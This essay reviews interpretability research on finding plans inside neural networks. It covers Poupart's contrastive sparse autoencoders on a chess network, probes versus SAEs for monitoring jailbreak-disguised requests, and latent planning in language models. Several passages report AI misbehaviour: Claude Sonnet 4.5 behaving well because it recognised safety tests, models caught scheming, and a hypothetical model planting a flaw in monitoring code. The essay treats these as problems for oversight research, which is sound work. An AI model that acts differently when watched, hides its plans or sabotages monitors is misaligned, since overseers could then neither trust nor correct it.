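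For the worse trajectories, Poupart removed the optimal moves and sampled from the rest. Poupart does not say whether this also applied to the opponent's moves. If it did, both sides were playing badly, and a "worse" trajectory could end well for the player. Schut and colleagues discarded pairs of nearly equal quality, but Poupart describes no such step. Either problem would make the labels noisy. Poupart acknowledges that the sampling choices may have biased the results and proposes comparing different strategies.

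The positions came from about 20,000 games in the archives of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs. Poupart left out the openings, then sampled trajectories from 200,000 positions for training and 20,000 for testing. (They give the total number of boards as 20 million, which would be 1,000 per game, so one of these figures is probably a slip.)

### What the numbers show

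The dictionary has 2,048 features, of which about 73 (roughly 3.5%) are active at a time. The autoencoder accounts for 81% of the variation in the activations (an R-squared of 0.81) on both the training and validation data. These figures suggest reasonable compression, but an autoencoder can compress activations well using features unrelated to planning. The contrastive loss stayed at 10.7, so the separation between common and differentiating features was incomplete.

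A more relevant check is whether a linear classifier can use the features to distinguish good trajectories from worse ones. Poupart reports the following results on unseen examples. Precision is the share of examples classified as good that were actually good, recall is the share of good examples that were classified as good, and F1 combines the two.

| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
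| Common ($c$) | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differentiating ($d$) | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

Poupart writes that the classifier did better with the $c$-features than with the $d$-features, but the table shows the opposite. The table is more likely to be right, since training explicitly pushed the $d$-features to carry this information.

Even so, the scores are low. If good and worse cases were equally common, flipping a coin would give an F1 of 0.5, and calling every case good would give 0.67. The $d$-features' score would then correspond to about 57% correct answers. The $c$-features, which are meant to capture only what the two trajectories have in common, also do slightly better than chance. They could not help the classifier if they had exactly the same strength in both trajectories, so they apparently encode some of the difference too.

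The autoencoder works on the activations for one square at a time, so the classifier probably had to judge a whole trajectory from a single square, which may have lowered its scores. Noisy labels would lower them too. Poupart does not report how well a classifier does on the original activations or on the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so these scores cannot show whether the contrastive training helped.

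### What the features look like

Poupart says they picked the example features by hand. One feature seems linked to protection. On one board, it is active on a king, on a traditionally safe square for that king and on the path between them. On another, the black king is in danger, and Poupart suggests bringing back the queen might be a safe move. A second feature seems linked to threats by rooks. In one position, it marks a square from which a black rook can give check, and in another, a white rook can capture a knight.

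These readings are plausible, but each rests on two boards from the 16 that most activated the feature. Those boards do not show how often the feature is active when there is no rook threat, or how many rook threats it misses. The method was designed to get beyond single positions, but these explanations describe protection and rook threats, which a player can see in a single position. Earlier work on AlphaZero had also already found linear representations of attacks. To show that a feature belongs to a plan, Poupart would have to compare its activity on the root board with its activity on the later board. Poupart concedes that the work did not concentrate on such comparisons and that its interpretations should eventually use pairs of boards.

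Other features were unwanted. One is mostly active on the corner square a1, whatever is happening in the game. Another is active on almost every square of a board from one trajectory and inactive on a different board, which suggests that the autoencoder memorised that trajectory. Poupart regards 153 common features as too specific because they were active in fewer than 0.1% of cases, and 119 differentiating features as too general because they were active in more than 10%.

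Inspecting 2,048 features by hand takes a lot of work, so Poupart tried to sort them automatically into a hierarchy based on when they are active. Some clusters appeared, but many features fell outside them. Clustering the test samples once by their common features and once by their differentiating features gave largely unrelated groupings, which suggests that the two sets carry different information but does not show that one of them carries plans.

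In a separate experiment, Poupart trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on different layers of the four checkpoints. The autoencoders tended to use more features at once on later layers and fewer on stronger checkpoints. Poupart warns against drawing firm conclusions from this. These autoencoders also lacked the contrastive loss, so the result isn't evidence about the new method.

### The reviews and what followed

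Poupart presented the work at two workshops in 2024, one on interpretable policies in reinforcement learning and one on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. On their website, Poupart summarized the ICML reviewers' main criticisms. The reviewers found too little detail about training and no comparison with ordinary sparse autoencoders or other methods. They were not convinced that a few hand-picked examples showed that the features matched real chess concepts, and they saw no use for the clusters. They also thought the classifier's scores were barely above the threshold and wanted evidence that the features affect the network's choice of moves.

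In a published reply, Poupart accepted most of these objections. They planned to compare CSAEs with ordinary sparse autoencoders and simple heuristic models, to remove features one at a time and measure the effect on the agent's decisions, and to present more features in detail. They had no clear idea how to make the clustering useful and considered dropping it. A proper benchmark would have answered many of the objections, but Poupart left it for later because of the work involved.

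Poupart carried out part of the plan for feature testing in the ICML poster, which reports a causal test on puzzles from Lichess. The paper contains no such test. They replaced the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, then removed each feature in turn. They measured how much the reconstruction deteriorated and how much the network's perplexity changed. Perplexity is higher when the network assigns lower probability to the moves. Removing CSAE features affected the network's performance more than removing ordinary SAE features did, but affected the reconstruction less.

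This is the best evidence for the contrastive method, because it suggests that the extra training selects features the network uses. Poupart calls the effect on performance "planning impact", but the experiment doesn't show that the effect is specific to planning, since removing a feature that records the enemy king's position would also make the network worse at puzzles. Poupart could have made the test stricter by comparing puzzles that seem to require look-ahead, such as those Jenner and colleagues selected, with puzzles that a weaker network can solve. The poster lists "shallow feature relevance analysis" among its limitations, along with shallow interpretation and problems with generalisation.

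Poupart does not seem to have published a revised paper. In January 2026 the preprint was still in its first version, submitted on 6 June 2024, and Poupart's publications page listed no successor. As of the start of 2025, the trained autoencoders in the project's public repository, lczero-planning's *saes*, had last changed in mid-2024. Poupart also did not use CSAEs in the chess example of the later TDHook paper.

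Others have worked on related problems. *Dual-Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Features of Musical Interpretation* describes a similar division of features for a music-generating network, with one part for the identity of a work and another for what varies between performances. For chess, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) uses a language model trained on 16 million human games. A linear probe can recover the board from the model's activations. Researchers can compare an autoencoder's features with known facts about the board instead of relying on their impression of a few examples. A benchmark for planning would also need known continuations, which the Lichess puzzles could supply.

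## The limits of these tools and their use on language models

Poupart has not reported finding a plan inside a language model in any paper or post, and has said little about whether the chess methods would work there. In the proposal, Poupart and Maudet write that explaining complex reasoning in language models "remains a challenge" and that researchers poorly understand the internal processes behind even basic abilities such as addition. They hope to monitor several agents at once, and one of the two kinds of agent they describe runs on language models. Poupart calls the chess paper's idea of explaining bigger models through the activations of smaller ones "highly promising" but reports no experiment on it.

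### Small steps towards language models and audits

The closest Poupart has come to using these tools on a language model is a GPT-2 chess project, which they describe as a hobby. For *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games* (2024), they gave the model each position as a line of text and trained it to predict the next move. Training took 12 hours on one graphics processor. They then built a viewer that projects the model's attention weights onto a chessboard.

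Much of the post concerns how such pictures can mislead. GPT-2 reads text in chunks called tokens, and it treats "nb", a knight next to a bishop, as a single token, so it is unclear which piece a weight on that token refers to. One attention head seemed to focus on knights, but only on those that shared a token with another piece. Poupart also brought the queen out early, in a sequence absent from the roughly 262,000 training games, and the model blundered by advancing the c7 pawn. Most heads in its last layer attended strongly to a different pawn, on e5. Poupart does not explain the blunder but presents it as a warning about attention maps. The post does not test whether the model looks ahead.

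In the TDHook paper, Poupart used GPT-2 again, this time to test a substitute for activation patching that takes less computation. Patching needs a separate run for every component tested, so it takes a lot of computation in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the output is to each activation. Poupart compared several versions of this estimate with real patching. Only the versions closely related to the plain gradient agreed with it, and the results of one recent version depended on which of its rules Poupart used. Anyone who wants to trace plans through a large language model will probably need a shortcut like this, and will have to check it against real patching first.

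*FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024) is a proposal, with no experiments. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets one party compute on another's data without decrypting it. Training on test questions makes a model's scores meaningless, and Poupart wants to use FHE to stop AI companies from doing it. An evaluator would encrypt the questions, and the company would run its model on them without being able to read them. In a stricter version, the answers would stay encrypted too, and the evaluator and the company would have to combine their parts of a key to decrypt the final score. Poupart concedes that this version is not feasible.

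The article also covers interpretability, but only methods that work from inputs and outputs alone, such as removing part of the input to see whether the answer changes. Poupart lists model internals as the first thing missing. Companies guard these internals because exposing them makes a model easier to copy, and Poupart would not trust a company to run the methods itself, since it could tamper with the results. An auditor working under this scheme could not use any of Poupart's methods for reading plans, because they all need model internals.

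### Who reads the features

Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, but someone still has to work out what each of its features represents. Poupart writes that this takes too much human labour to scale. Other researchers have used language models to read a feature's strongest examples and suggest what the feature represents. The proposal mentions this as a way to increase scale, but the chess paper cautions that people find such methods hard to supervise, and that keeping a human involved may be the only way to avoid relying on "yet another black box", especially where the task needs expert knowledge. Poupart also says that training good SAEs proved difficult.

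This caution is hard to reconcile with the hope of monitoring many agents automatically. People could name the important features once and then let software monitor them, but that works only if a feature keeps its meaning in situations people never examined. Automated scores can also hide problems. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, point out that a few unreadable features barely change an average over randomly chosen ones, even if those few are active most of the time. Such a score might not reveal the overly general features in Poupart's dictionary.

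In their 2025 position paper, Poupart, Aurélie Beynier and Nicolas Maudet raise the more basic difficulty that nobody has a set of correct explanations to check these methods against. They warn that some explanations are illusions and that the methods often produce metrics with "limited predictive power", and they conclude that "claims should be reasonable". They ask for standard evaluations, including tests on data unlike the data used to develop a method.

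### Explaining a trained model or building a readable one

Despite these problems, Poupart and colleagues prefer direct interpretability to models designed to be readable, such as decision trees or networks that must predict a set of named concepts and then base their decisions on them. Researchers can also train a simpler model to imitate a complicated one.

They object that these approaches scale badly. They argue that a rigid design often reduces performance and misses behaviour that emerges when several agents interact. Imitation takes a lot of compute and has difficulty reproducing a complex model across all situations. Direct methods work on models that already exist, during or after training. This practical argument is strongest for language models, because someone who has to oversee one this year cannot wait for a readable replacement that performs as well.

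Poupart and colleagues admit that a direct explanation may be wrong, because it is a second account of what the network did. The case for readable models starts from this weakness. A small decision tree's explanation is the calculation itself, so a supervisor can follow the branches and know that no other reason played a part. If a mistake would be very harmful and a simple model can do the job, it is reasonable to give up some performance to use one.

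The readable designs are hard to apply to planning, though, because someone has to choose the named concepts in advance. This is difficult for chess plans and harder for those of a general-purpose agent. Poupart and colleagues don't compare the two approaches experimentally, and they accept that hybrid designs may be necessary.

### Checking features against known facts

Board games offer a partial answer to the lack of correct explanations. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. The chess model never sees a board, yet 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared their features with a catalogue $G$ of facts that a program can check, such as "there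 is a knight on f3". One of their scores is coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_i F_1(f_i, g)$$

They compute coverage by finding the feature $f_i$ that best detects each fact $g$, measured by F1, and averaging these best scores. If the catalogue has two facts, and the best features for them score 0.9 and 0.5, coverage is 0.7. A second score measures how well someone could rebuild the whole board from features that are right at least 95% of the time when they are active.

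Many of the features reflected only surface properties of the text, but others passed the 95% standard for real chess concepts. One detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Another detected moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin. This supports Poupart's expectation that SAEs can find chess concepts without labels, and shows that the approach can work in a language model. The evidence is firmer than for Poupart's own rook-threat feature. But the catalogue mostly describes the present position rather than a plan, and useful features that nobody thought to list are not counted.

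A newer test shows that an SAE can reconstruct data well and still miss most of the features behind it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what an SAE should find. In the ICML version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. The percentages may differ for a real network, but the result is a reason not to read much into the similar reconstruction score of Poupart's autoencoder.

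### Probes against sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks and altered others so that they looked harmful but were not. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

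A linear probe on the full activations was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse on unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

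Probes, the simpler tool, therefore worked better for automatic monitoring. This weakens the hope that SAE features would be the natural thing to monitor, though Poupart chose SAEs for a different kind of task. People can label examples of harmful intent and use them to train a probe. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, writes that SAEs are "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations that researchers did not expect, but do worse than probes and other simple methods when researchers already know the concept they want to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda reports having become "a big convert to probes".

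Even the advantage of SAEs in discovery is disputed. SAEs had helped Smith and colleagues find accidental differences in their data, such as formatting that revealed which requests were harmful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results on such problems with simple methods that don't use SAEs. The newsletter post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, however, calls the field's loss of interest an overcorrection. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as one tool among several but gave basic research on them a lower priority.

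One of Nanda's examples resembles Poupart's idea. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had seemed perfectly behaved in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took its activations for a prompt about being in a test and subtracted those for a prompt about talking to a real user. They could use the resulting direction to stop the model from treating an evaluation as one. Like Poupart, they compared two cases that differ in the property being studied, but they didn't train a dictionary. In the TDHook appendix, Poupart reports that a difference between averages located visual concepts better than a trained classifier did. The average difference between activations from good and worse trajectories would therefore be an obvious baseline for the contrastive autoencoder, but Poupart has not published that comparison.

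### Planning in language models

Language models can write out a plan before acting, and researchers have caught models scheming by reading this text. A plan that never appears in the text is harder for a supervisor to detect.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found the first causal evidence of such planning in 2025, in a study of rhyming couplets that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" controlled the choice of that word, and when Lindsey's team intervened on such features, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

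Hanna and Ameisen turn this into a two-part definition. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the preceding words to fit it. They argue that predicting future words with a probe is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict the next numbers from a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which doesn't require planning.

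Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is planning "accountant" should continue with "an". The two smallest models always produced "a", while the largest correctly produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen then examined the models with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a component's output from its input. They found features for the planned word that were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five where a model had failed made it much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

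Longer plans were rarer. When writing couplets, the largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the rhyme did not prepare for it, since the models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original wording as from the wording they produced under the intervention. The largest model does sometimes seem to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

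These results support Poupart's belief that sparse features can reveal planning, and they extend it to language models. They give less support to the design of the contrastive autoencoder. The "accountant" feature appears to represent the word wherever it comes up, even where nothing is being planned. It is part of a plan when it is active before the model writes the word and affects the words leading up to it. If chess networks work in the same way, the separate set of planning features that Poupart's training tries to create may not exist. Researchers would do better to study when ordinary features become active and what they cause.

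The results are mixed for Poupart's idea of explaining large models with small ones. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of the same planning features as the largest, and boosting those features corrected the smaller models' errors, so researchers might be able to use a small model to learn what to look for in a large one. But planning features were seldom active in the smallest models. A supervisor would most want explanations of the plans that only a large model can make, and a small model may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

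Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the choice of tool depends on the task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that linear probes trained on ordinary text predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, in every layer of three models. This test was a control to confirm that the signal the researchers were looking for is specific to certain tasks. A monitor that probes for distant words would therefore find nothing in most text. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports a replication of the rhyming result on open models. Every method based on directions in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, failed for planning, although such methods succeeded for recalling facts. Sparse features did detect the planning. If that holds more widely, DeepMind's preference for probes may not apply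 to planning, and Poupart's choice of sparse features looks better than it did in 2025.

All of these plans are a few words long, and Qwen-3's 14-billion-parameter model is far weaker than the best current systems. Planning grew with model size, so stronger systems probably plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may push it to plan more, because it must then continue from its earlier choices. That would make language-model agents more like the game-playing networks Poupart studies.

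### Deceptive plans

Researchers who can read a planned word are still far from being able to detect deception. The "accountant" experiments started from a known answer and traced its causes backwards. Hanna and Ameisen note that a hidden goal may never produce a single revealing word to start from. Researchers would first have to find an internal direction that represents something broader, such as why the model made a particular suggestion.

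Nanda does not think interpretability can certify that a model is honest. They consider the old goal of fully reverse-engineering a model, "so we can say for sure there's no deception there", too narrow a reason for the research, and say the field will not solve safety by itself. Finding a deceptive plan would be strong evidence, but failing to find one proves little as long as the tools lose information and people can mislabel features. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools capture poorly. Poupart's strong claim for interpretability in 2023 does not fit this evidence. The proposal's softer wording is easier to defend, particularly if people use probes that need little compute for routine monitoring, alongside other methods.

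Nanda thinks investigating incidents is a more tractable use. If a model puts a serious security flaw into monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was confused or did so on purpose, and they need evidence that will convince other people. Poupart's method may also suit this work better than live monitoring, because investigators have the flawed code and can write a safe version, which would give a contrastive autoencoder the pair it needs. Nobody has yet tried the method on such a case.
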